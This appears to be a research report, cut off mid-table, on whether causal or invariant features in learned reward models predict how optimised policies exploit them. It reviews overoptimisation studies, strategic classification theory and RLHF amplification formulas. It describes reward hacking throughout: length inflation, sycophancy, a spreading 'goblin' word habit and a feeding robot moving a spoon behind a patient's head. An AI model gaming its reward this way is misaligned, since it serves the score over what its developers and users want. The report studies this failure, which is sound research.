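# Whether causal or invariant features in learned reward models predict how optimising agents exploit them

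## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A reward model is a program that learns from human or AI judgements to score an AI system's behaviour. Developers use one when they cannot write down what they want as a formula, as is usual for a chatbot's answers and many robot tasks. They then train the system to earn high scores by adjusting its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions or writing responses. The score stands in for the true reward, which is whatever the designers want maximised, but the two can differ. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score but lowers the true reward or leaves it unchanged.

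One proposal for predicting where a reward model will fail is to examine its input features, which are measurable properties of a response or state, such as length, tone, correctness or the distance between a robot's hand and its target. Some features cause quality, while others only correlate with it in the training data. If agents exploit only the second kind, a developer could list a reward model's weak points before training an agent against it.

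OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small case in which such a list would have been useful. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Later, the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained a creature word with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The creature words had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause.

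OpenAI does not say how it built this signal, so it may not have been a learned reward model in the strict sense. It is still a relevant kind of failure, because the designers wanted playfulness and the signal rewarded a word that goes along with it. The comparison that exposed this preference needed only the reward signal and pairs of outputs, so in principle OpenAI could have run it much earlier, but it had no reason to count goblins rather than puns or exclamation marks. The designers would have liked to know which of the many things their reward happened to favour would spread, and whether that would do any harm.

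### Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

Raters seldom hand out scores. They usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer has to get from picks to scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For language models, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives it in this form:

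$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $q$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so they have no natural zero. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) apply the same formula to whole robot trajectories, scoring each by the sum of the rewards at every step.

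Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the picks in the data come out as probable as possible. A simplified case shows what this does to features. Let the score be a weighted sum of features, and let $p$ be the probability that the model currently assigns to the pick the rater really made. Each comparison then pushes the weight of a feature in proportion to

$$(1-p)\,\big(\text{feature in the chosen response} - \text{feature in the rejected response}\big).$$

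If chosen responses are longer than rejected ones, and nothing else in the model yet explains the choices, the weight on length goes up. The expression doesn't depend on why the longer response was chosen. Chosen responses do tend to be longer in real preference data, according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and reward models have also given higher scores to responses with exclamation marks. Real reward models are neural networks rather than weighted sums, but they learn from the same kind of comparisons.

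With the reward model in hand, a developer can optimise against it in two common ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy alone: it draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To stop it from wandering too far, developers often subtract a penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}).$$

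The first term is the average score under the policy $\pi$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often produces outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for a thousand draws and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

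Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled. As optimisation against the smaller models continued, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given $d$. It acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

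A falling gold score shows that something went wrong, but not which feature caused it. A feature is amplified if it becomes more common under optimisation, whether or not this does harm. It is exploited if its change under optimisation raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls as a result. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning on the language model Qwen3-8B doubled the average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). Chat quality also improved, so the doubling alone shows only amplification. The evidence for exploitation is a second run with a rescaled reward, which reached comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens. The extra tokens in the first run had apparently raised the learned reward without improving quality much.

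### Causes, correlates and invariant sets

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define the basic causal terms in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and some noise. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one variable's equation, for instance with a fixed value. Variables downstream of it still follow their own equations, so their values may change, while variables upstream keep the values they had.

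Their running example is a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. Contributions and skill will correlate whether practice makes people skilled or skilled people like to contribute. An applicant who contributes more to get hired becomes a better engineer only in the first case, but the company's hiring records may look alike in both.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) illustrates the split with an insurer that sets premiums using a formula that predicts whether a driver will file a claim. The formula uses the car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which correlate with claims. Drivers can query the formula for a quote. Installing safety features changes both the real and the predicted chance of a claim, while choosing a colour that lowers the premium changes only the prediction.

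The number of safety features is a causal feature because changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the target, which here is the claim. Colour is a spurious feature because it correlates with the target in the training data, but changing it alone does not change the target. Choosing a colour to lower the premium is gaming, which means changing a predictor's inputs to improve its output without improving the outcome it predicts.

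Invariance is a property of a set of features across a collection of environments. An environment is a setting or data source with its own distribution. Examples are a region, a group of raters, and the car market before or after drivers learn the formula. A set of features is invariant when the target's conditional distribution given those features is the same in every environment considered.

For example, suppose that cautious drivers prefer grey cars, that caution does not affect how many safety features a car has, and that the insurer cannot observe caution. At first, owners of grey cars are more likely to be cautious. Once grey cars earn a discount, reckless drivers buy them too, and the claim rate among grey cars rises. The claim rate among all cars with four safety features, whatever their colour, does not change. Safety features alone therefore form an invariant set, which stops being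 invariant if colour is added.

Invariant features are not always causal, because an invariant set may also contain effects of the target that the agent cannot tamper with. The guarantees that Kühne and colleagues prove for such sets depend on what the agent can alter. Causal features can also predict poorly in practice. Kühne and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues of insurers that monitor drivers for a limited period and set prices by the result. People drove differently while they were monitored, and the predictions got worse. Driving style surely causes accidents, but the insurers' predictions suffered because they measured it only temporarily.

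For reward models, "target" can mean either the rater's label or the true reward. A feature causes the label if changing it changes which response the rater picks. Agreement with the user's mistaken opinion may well do this. A feature causes the true reward if changing it makes the response better or worse by the designers' standard. A factual error makes the response worse by that standard even when no rater notices it.

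Flattery can be causal for the label but spurious for the true reward, so a reward model that has learned the causes of the label perfectly will still reward flattery. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimisation. Their experiment excludes this gap because it defines the gold model's score as the true reward.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

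In 1975, before reward models existed, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down when policymakers start to base decisions on it. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The paper's term "regulator" means whoever uses the measure to guide decisions.

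- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes on the system, and the intervention itself breaks the relation.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the relation.

Only the causal variant of Goodhart's law involves mistaking correlation for cause, and it can occur without that mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a good model of wind speed to build so many windmills that they slow the wind. If a regulator misreads the causal graph but only selects among existing cases, without intervening, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the result as regressional or extremal.

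Gao and colleagues use the term in the looser sense that the proposal about features relies on. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi formalise such cases in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They distinguish three causal structures, including a common cause, in which a model that ignores the structure as it learns ends up with a measure at odds with the goal.

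The same feature can also fail without being spurious. Longer answers may really be better within the range the raters saw, say because they are more complete, but stop being better beyond it. A reward model that has learned "longer is always better" then fails in the extremal way. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in their gold scores, and they expect causal failures to behave much like noise. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not run an experiment to isolate the variants.

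Noise deserves some attention too, since it involves no identifiable feature at all. Let the measure equal the goal plus independent noise, with a normal distribution for each. Every extra point of the measure then brings, on average, this fraction of a point of the goal:

$$\frac{\text{Var(goal)}}{\text{Var(goal)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

When the goal and the noise have equal variances, half of the optimisation is wasted, but the goal never falls. This result depends heavily on the distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure. Hard optimisation is then harmful even though the reward model relies on no identifiable spurious feature.

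### Three claims to test

The proposal that causal features are safe and spurious ones are the weak points bundles together several statements that could be true or false independently. This report tests three:

1. The features that optimisation exploits are spurious.
2. The spurious features that a reward model uses get exploited.
3. Somebody can sort features into causal and spurious before optimisation starts.

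Each has a counterpart for invariance, which replaces "spurious" with "related to the target differently in different environments". Every version requires stating whether the target is the rater's label or the true reward.

If exploited features are always spurious, dividing features into causal and spurious ones will miss none of them. To test this, a researcher starts with a training run in which the learned reward went up and the true reward went down. The researcher looks for the feature responsible and then checks whether that feature causes the true reward. Simulated robots suit this test because the experimenter wrote the true reward and knows what enters into it. Even so, the result can be hard to classify. Tien and colleagues trained a robot to feed a patient, using a reward model whose training data included few approaches from anywhere but the front. The reward model learned to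 favour a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is clearly a causal feature, but the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward.

A spurious feature that agents do not exploit is a false alarm. The relevant evidence comes from audits that list what a reward model favours and from experiments that plant a known flaw, provided a training run follows to show which features increase and whether the true reward falls. Miller and colleagues give a reason to expect some false alarms. They construct a predictor that uses only an effect of the target, which is a spurious feature by the definition above. The agent in their example incurs a penalty for changing the cause, the effect or both, and its best response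 improves the target by $-C_{12}$, where $C_{12}$ is the penalty term for changing the two together. When that term is negative, changing both together is easier, so the agent improves the target as well as the effect, much as a student may find that learning the material is the easiest way to get a good mark.

Simulations also suggest that an imperfect reward often does no visible damage. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect rewards in a wide range of small artificial environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They mixed their rewards at random, without regard to causal structure, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents exploit spurious features.

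To predict exploitation, a developer has to sort the features before optimisation, so explanations that come after exploitation do not count. The developer can use the preference data, data from several environments, and tests that alter one feature of a response and score it again. The strongest evidence is a forecast that someone wrote down before a training run and checked afterwards. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because a reward model can have low test error and still lead to poor behaviour once a policy optimises it, which Tien and colleagues call reward misidentification.

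The goblins would have been hard to classify as causal or non-causal, even for someone who had thought to look for them. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The word may have added some playfulness the first time, in which case it was a causal feature that became a nuisance through repetition.

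## When predictors built on causal or invariant features resist gaming

People respond to a scoring formula much as a policy responds to a reward model, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly when a formula can withstand them. The setting takes its name from *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. An institution publishes a decision rule $f$, and a person with features $x$ then chooses the change $a$ that maximises

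$$f(x+a) - c(a;x),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Much of the early work treated every such change as manipulation and tried to design rules that were robust to it.

Kühne and colleagues describe a real case of gaming in US credit scores. The scores count "authorized-user" accounts, typically credit cards that the applicant may use without being liable for the charges. For $1,000 to $2,000, credit repair companies add an applicant's name to a stranger's old and well-kept account. This raises the score without making the applicant more likely to repay a loan. Brevoort, Avery and Canner estimated that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. In 2007, the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule on equal access to credit, it reduced their weight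 instead. Ignoring them would have left the score's overall accuracy statistically unchanged but made it significantly less accurate for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

A borrowed account is an obvious proxy once someone points it out. Miller and colleagues prove that no general method for rewarding real improvement can avoid the causal question. They measure the improvement that a rule brings about as

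$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the target. A rule with positive $I(f)$ encourages improvement, and they class any other rule as encouraging gaming.

Their proof assumes a procedure that takes data and a cost function, and either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose that A and B are linked in a causal graph, but nobody knows which causes which. Make B the target, and choose a cost function that lets people change only A. If A causes B, some rule will lead people to improve B by changing A, and the procedure will find one. If B causes A, changing A does not affect B, so the procedure will report that no such rule exists. Running the procedure once per link therefore gives the direction of every arrow in the graph, which observational data alone cannot determine in general.

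The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which fails if the cause helps some people exactly as much as it harms others. Experiments could still reveal which features cause which. But a developer who has only a fixed set of comparisons must get causal knowledge some other way to reliably build reward models that encourage real quality.

People's responses to a rule can help reveal which features are causal. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies an institution that predicts with a weighted sum of features and refits the weights after each batch of people. Each person spends a budget on the one feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose a university's admissions formula gives school grades a weight of 1 and the make of the parents' car a weight of 0.2, but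 grades cost twenty times as much to improve. Applicants will rent expensive cars, which don't help them at university. The correlation between cars and success therefore weakens in the next batch of data, and the formula gives cars less weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, if the institution breaks ties between equally good fits in a suitable way, people eventually invest in every feature and the weights approach the true effects.

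This method works only if people change their features instead of faking them, and if the institution then observes the true outcome. It is also harder when features change together, and it can't separate the effects of two features that always do. A developer could do something similar by collecting new labels on a trained policy's responses and refitting the reward model. But raters who like flattery would keep rating it highly, so their labels wouldn't show that it is spurious. Even with perfect labels, the developer would learn which features were spurious only after the policy had exploited them, which is too late to predict the exploitation.

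### A game between a predictor and an agent

Kühne and colleagues ask what an institution can guarantee before anyone has responded. In their game, a leader publishes a function that predicts a target $Y$ from features $X_1, \dots, X_d$. A follower then intervenes on some of the features to serve its own objective, and the leader bears the resulting prediction error. The leader must know which features the follower can alter, but not what the follower wants or what it gives up to make the changes. The follower may fix a feature at one value, randomise it or make it depend on other features, but may not change the equation that produces $Y$.

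Let $E$ stand for the environment, which the follower's choice determines. In symbols, a set of features $S$ is invariant when

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". This has to hold in every environment that the follower could create, and not only in those that supplied the training data. The matching predictor is the average of $Y$ given those features, $f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$.

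The direct causes of $Y$ always form an invariant set in this game, because the follower cannot change the equation that determines $Y$ from them. If that equation adds independent noise to a function of the causes, the expected squared error of a predictor based on the causes equals the variance of the noise, whatever the follower does.

For any invariant set and any environment $e$, averaging the predictions gives

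$$\mathbb{E}_e[f_S(X)] = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big] = \mathbb{E}_e[Y].$$

This identity, which Kühne and colleagues use as a step in a proof, explains why invariance protects against gaming. The average prediction equals the average target in every environment, so a follower can raise the average prediction only by raising the average target. The identity requires the exact conditional average and a feature set that is actually invariant, and most of the trouble with reward models comes from failing to meet these two requirements.

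### The stable blanket

Using only the causes is safe in this game, but it can discard useful information. For example, the reading on a sealed thermometer is a good guide to a room's temperature. It is a spurious feature by the definition used so far, because changing it would not change the temperature, but it is safe to rely on if nobody can tamper with it. Kühne and colleagues use a set called the stable blanket, which Pfister and colleagues introduced in 2021, to keep such features and drop the ones that the follower can tamper with.

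Their running example has five features. The follower can alter $X_1$ and $X_4$.

| Feature | Place in the graph | Can the follower alter it directly? | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | Direct cause of $Y$ | Yes | Yes |
| $X_2$ | Upstream of $Y$ | No | Yes |
| $X_3$ | Effect of $Y$ | No | Yes |
| $X_4$ | Effect of $Y$ | Yes | No |
| $X_5$ | Effect of $X_4$ | No, but it changes with $X_4$ | No |

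To build the blanket, take the direct effects of $Y$ that the follower can alter, and call these and everything downstream of them forbidden. Let $C$ be the direct effects of $Y$ that remain. Then

$$\text{SB}(Y) = \text{PA}(Y) \,\cup\, C \,\cup\, \big(\text{PA}(C) \setminus \{Y\}\big),$$

where PA means "the direct causes of". The last part is there because an effect is easier to interpret when its other causes are known. A thermometer near a radiator, for instance, is more informative to someone who knows whether the radiator is on.

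Whether a feature is forbidden depends on what the follower can change. $X_3$ and $X_4$ are both spurious effects of $Y$, but the follower can game only $X_4$. The follower can also change $X_1$, but it stays in the blanket because changing it changes $Y$.

Kühne and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that, in every environment, the stable-blanket predictor has an expected error at least as low as any predictor that avoids the forbidden features. In particular, it does at least as well as a predictor based on the causes alone. This doesn't settle which predictor to publish, because the follower might respond to one of them more harmfully than to the other. Theorem 3 deals with this for two kinds of follower:

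- An adversary that tries to make the leader's error as large as possible. The blanket has the lower error in every environment, so its worst case is no worse either.
- A follower that wants to push the average prediction up or down, minus some cost of doing so. By the identity above, both predictors have the same average in any given environment. The follower therefore makes the same choice whichever one the leader publishes, and Lemma 2 applies to the outcome.

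With other objectives the order can reverse, so that the causal predictor has a lower error than the blanket. In one counterexample, the follower chooses between two environments and wants the average squared prediction to be small. If the blanket is used, the follower picks the environment where its error is 1/4 over the one where it would predict perfectly. The follower switches to that second environment if the causal predictor is used, and the error there is 2/9.

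### When the conditions fail

Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues gives conditions under which no predictor that uses the forbidden features has a better worst case than the blanket. One pair of sufficient conditions is fairly easy to check. First, from any environment, the follower must be able to replace all the effects of $Y$ within its reach with pure noise, leaving everything else unchanged. Second, no other direct effect of $Y$ may lie downstream of those effects. The tampered features then don't help a predictor in the noisy environment, where the blanket gives the best possible prediction.

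Their Example 7 breaks the second condition. The target $Y$ is a fair coin. The follower controls $X_2$, which may depend on $Y$. Another feature, $X_1$, equals $Y$ when $X_2 = 0$, but differs from $Y$ with probability $p < 1/2$ when $X_2 = 1$. The follower can't alter $X_1$ directly, but $X_1$ is downstream of $X_2$, so both features are forbidden. The blanket is empty, and the best prediction without features is always a probability of 1/2, which has an average squared error of 1/4.

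That is needlessly cautious, because $X_1$ remains good evidence however the follower behaves. A predictor that trusts $X_1$ completely when $X_2 = 0$ and with probability $1-p$ when $X_2 = 1$ has an error of at most $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when $p = 0.1$. The blanket predictor's extra error comes from discarding an effect of the target that the follower could degrade only a little, not from gaming. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for regression with squared error, every graph that breaks the second condition allows an example of this kind.

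A predictor can also look invariant in the training data and fail later. In another of their examples, $X_1$ is the target plus a shift and some noise, while $X_2$ is the same shift plus some noise. The target and every noise term have variance 1. The shift differs between environments but cancels in the difference $X_1 - X_2$. Predicting $(X_1 - X_2)/3$ gives a squared error of 2/3 in every training environment, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores both features, and it passes several standard tests of invariance. If a follower then replaces $X_1$ with noise, the error rises to at least 11/9. The training data did not reveal this weakness because no training environment shifted one feature without the other.

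A follower won't necessarily do this. Kühne and colleagues consider a version with a fixed shift of $-1$ and a follower that wants a low average prediction. Replacing $X_1$ with noise would raise that average from 0 to 1/3, so the follower leaves $X_1$ alone and the error stays at 2/3. An audit would rightly flag the predictor as fragile, but this follower has no reason to exploit the weakness.

### Simulations and a physical test

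Kühne and colleagues tested their results on data simulated from the five-feature graph. They trained a neural network as the follower, to alter $X_1$ and $X_4$, up to a set limit, either to increase the leader's squared error or to lower its prediction. In a linear version with exact predictors, the error didn't change with the limit for the predictor based on the causes or the one based on the stable blanket, and the stable blanket predictor had the lower error. A predictor that used all five features did well when the limit was low, but its error rose sharply as the limit increased.

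In a nonlinear version, the predictors had to learn from finite data. Both safe predictors remained far more stable than the all-feature predictor, but their errors were no longer constant. For the causal predictor, the increase came entirely from estimation error, because the follower could move the features towards regions where the fitted function differed from the true average. With more training data, the curves for both safe predictors flattened, while the all-feature predictor stayed unstable. So a follower can exploit even a predictor that uses only causes, if the predictor has learned their effects imperfectly.

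The physical test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with an adjustable light source and infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The target was a yes-or-no variable computed from the first infrared sensor. The follower could interfere with the two sensors at the third position, and its objective was to lower the average prediction. It had 49 candidate environments and could take 500 measurements in each before choosing one. It could improve its objective only against the predictor that used every feature. That predictor also had the highest error when the follower could choose freely among the environments.

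The experiment also showed how easily a leader can get the graph wrong. The published information about the device suggested a graph in which the stable blanket contained only the light settings. Statistical tests contradicted this graph, and Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause such as background lighting. With that cause added, the blanket also includes the two sensors at the second position. A method given data from three training environments but no graph selected exactly this larger set and matched the lowest error at all but the tightest limits. This is encouraging, but the tunnel has few variables, and the follower had few options to choose from.

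### The price of leaving features out

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out what an institution loses by using only causal features. In their example, a lender predicts whether applicants will repay. Income affects repayment, while education only correlates with repayment, because a hidden variable, socioeconomic background, influences both. Applicants will spend up to a budget $\delta$ to turn a rejection into an approval.

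If background matters only within a limited range of incomes, the lender may lose nothing. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that applicants repay exactly when income plus background is at least 1, and that background is either 0 or 0.4. Applicants with an income of 1 or more always repay, and those below 0.6 never do. Góis and colleagues call the range in between the ambiguous region, where the outcome depends on background. A lender that ignores education and demands an income of 1 will at first turn away some people who would have repaid. But if applicants can raise their incomes by 0.4, everyone in the ambiguous region moves up to 1 and does repay. Anyone who still falls short would have defaulted. After applicants adapt, the lender makes no mistakes, and this remains true if they turn out to be willing to raise their incomes by more than 0.4.

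Theorem 4.6 generalises this with an effort threshold, defined as the greatest distance from any point in the ambiguous region to the region's upper edge. Once the budget reaches this threshold, a rule that uses only causal features has zero error after people adapt. The theorem assumes that enough effort on the causes can always outweigh the hidden variable, and that pushing the causes in the right direction never makes the outcome worse. In simulations, Góis and colleagues searched for the best linear rule at each budget and found that its weight on the spurious feature fell to zero as the budget grew. A rule that used both features did badly when people had a larger budget than it was designed for.

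When outcomes are partly random and background matters at every income, the causal rule does lose something. Góis and colleagues split the loss after adaptation into three terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{incomplete information} + \text{transfer error} + \text{remaining randomness}.$$

Transfer error is the extra loss from using a rule fitted to data from before people adapted. It is zero for the best causal rule, since the link between causes and outcome hasn't changed. But that rule leaves out the information about background that education would have provided. The loss this adds is at most the entropy of the background variable, a measure of how uncertain it is. For a background as unpredictable as a coin toss, the limit is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 units of loss. A rule that uses every feature has less of this added loss, but its transfer error has no upper limit, because applicants can change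 how well education predicts repayment by any amount. Which rule is better therefore depends on how much people adapt, and the causal rule may well be worse when they adapt little.

### What an agent has reason to influence

Everitt, Carey and colleagues approach the problem from the agent's side in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021), using a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for the agent's decision and utility. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. If such a path exists, at least some models with that graph give the agent the incentive.

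One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show people and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system can have an incentive to shift those opinions. Rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions removes that incentive, because shifting their opinions no longer changes the reward.

The criterion doesn't distinguish spurious variables from causal ones. In the insurer's case, the car's colour and its safety features both lie on a path from the driver's choice to the premium, so the driver can have a reason to change either. Telling gaming from improvement also requires checking whether a path leads from the variable to the claim. The criterion still helps narrow down which features might be gamed, because it rules out any that the predictor ignores or that the agent can't affect, such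 as a sealed thermometer.

### From loan applicants to language models

Neither Kühne and colleagues nor Góis and colleagues study reward models, so applying their results to one is an inference from the definitions. In that application, the developer is the leader, the policy is the follower and the reward model is the published predictor. The policy's objective fits well because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises an average score minus a term that doesn't depend on the reward model, as the second kind of follower in Theorem 3 does.

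A borrower can alter a few entries in a credit record, whereas a language model writes the whole response. Careful answers may tend to have a confident tone and tidy formatting because the writer knows the subject, but a policy can produce both without that knowledge. The policy can manipulate every effect of quality that appears in the text in this way, so all of them are forbidden, and the stable blanket shrinks to the causes of quality. Theorem 3 then compares the causal predictor with itself. The only effects that could stay in the blanket are outside the response and beyond the policy's control. The result of running a program against hidden tests might qualify, as long as the agent cannot edit the tests.

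Even the causes are safe only if they share no hidden cause with the target. Kühne and colleagues note that if the follower can alter a cause of $Y$, and something unobserved affects both that cause and $Y$, there may be no invariant set. This could easily happen with written answers. Writing out the steps of a solution may improve an answer, but people who do so may also be more careful in other ways. If a reward model were fitted to their answers, its reward for the steps would include some of the benefit of that care. A policy that added steps without the care would then earn more reward than the steps deserved, even though the steps do cause better answers.

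The optimisation method also matters. The theorems are about interventions, whereas best-of-n only selects among responses that the policy would have written anyway. Suppose a reward model scored each response at the exact average quality of the policy's responses with the same features. The response it picked would then, on average, be as good as its score, even if some of the features were spurious, because a confident tone would still come with as much knowledge as it usually does. If best-of-n fails, it must therefore be for another reason, such as errors in the scores or raters who judged by the wrong standard. Reinforcement learning can break the link between tone and knowledge by teaching the policy to sound confident whether or not it knows the answer.

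All of these guarantees assume the exact conditional average, but developers have only an estimate. Kühne and colleagues note that training data can determine the exact predictor only over the range of features they cover. When interventions push a learned predictor beyond that range, its accuracy depends on assumptions about extrapolation, which they leave aside. Optimisation against a reward model regularly leads outside that range, as it did when the feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head. If the target is the rater's label rather than the true reward, the identity guarantees only that a higher score brings a better label.

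## Which features optimisation raises, and why causal ones can be exploited too

The theorems about predictors and followers do not determine which features a policy will change. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a formula gives the exact answer, at least when training reaches its ideal end point. A feature becomes more common if responses that have more of it tend to score higher, whether or not the feature causes quality.

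### How fast each feature rises

Take a single prompt, with starting policy $\pi_0$ and learned reward $r$. Training maximises the same objective as before, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, with the penalty weight now written $\beta$ instead of $\lambda$. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response $y$ by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

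To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$, and put this into the objective. The objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. If one response scores one point higher than another, optimisation with $\beta = 2$ multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.65. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies that ratio by 7.4.

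Now let $t = 1/\beta$ measure the strength of optimisation, so that $t = 0$ gives the starting policy. Differentiating $\log \pi_t(y)$ with respect to $t$ gives $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]$. A response therefore gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses probability if it scores below. For any feature $g$, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_t[r])\big] = \text{Cov}_t(g, r).$$

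A feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the current policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this and applies it to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for the training process described earlier. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also describes RLHF as this kind of exponential reweighting, and argues that it can amplify errors in the learned reward.

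If $g$ is the learned reward $r$, the covariance is the variance of $r$, so the learned reward never falls. If $g$ is the true reward $R$, the rate is $\text{Cov}_t(R, r)$. The true reward therefore starts to fall exactly when better responses from the current policy begin to get lower learned rewards on average.

Shapira and colleagues also give the total change between the starting policy and the optimised one:

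$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

The right side involves only the starting policy, so a developer could in principle estimate it before training by sampling responses and scoring them. But when $\beta$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on rare responses with very high scores, and an ordinary sample may contain none of them.

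Best-of-n follows a similar formula. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of starting responses that score no higher than $y$. The change in the feature's average is then $n\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, U^{n-1})$. As $n$ grows, the features that become more common are those over-represented among the very highest-scoring responses.

These formulas treat each prompt separately and assume that training can adjust the probability of every response freely. Real training changes a network's shared parameters, so a habit that raises reward on some prompts can spread to others where it doesn't. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread this way to responses without the Nerdy prompt. A covariance computed only on those responses could not have predicted the spread.

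### One spurious feature, three outcomes

A small example shows the difference between a feature's causal status and what optimisation does to it. Each response has a quality $q$, which is the true reward, and a spurious feature $s$, such as a confident tone. Both are 0 or 1, and each equals 1 in half of the starting responses. We set $\beta = 2$.

| Learned reward | How often $q$ and $s$ agree at the start | Good responses after training | Confident responses after training |
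|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 80% | 62% | 57% |
| $q + 2s$ | 50% (independent) | 62% | 73% |
| $q + 2s$ | 20% | 48% | 67% |

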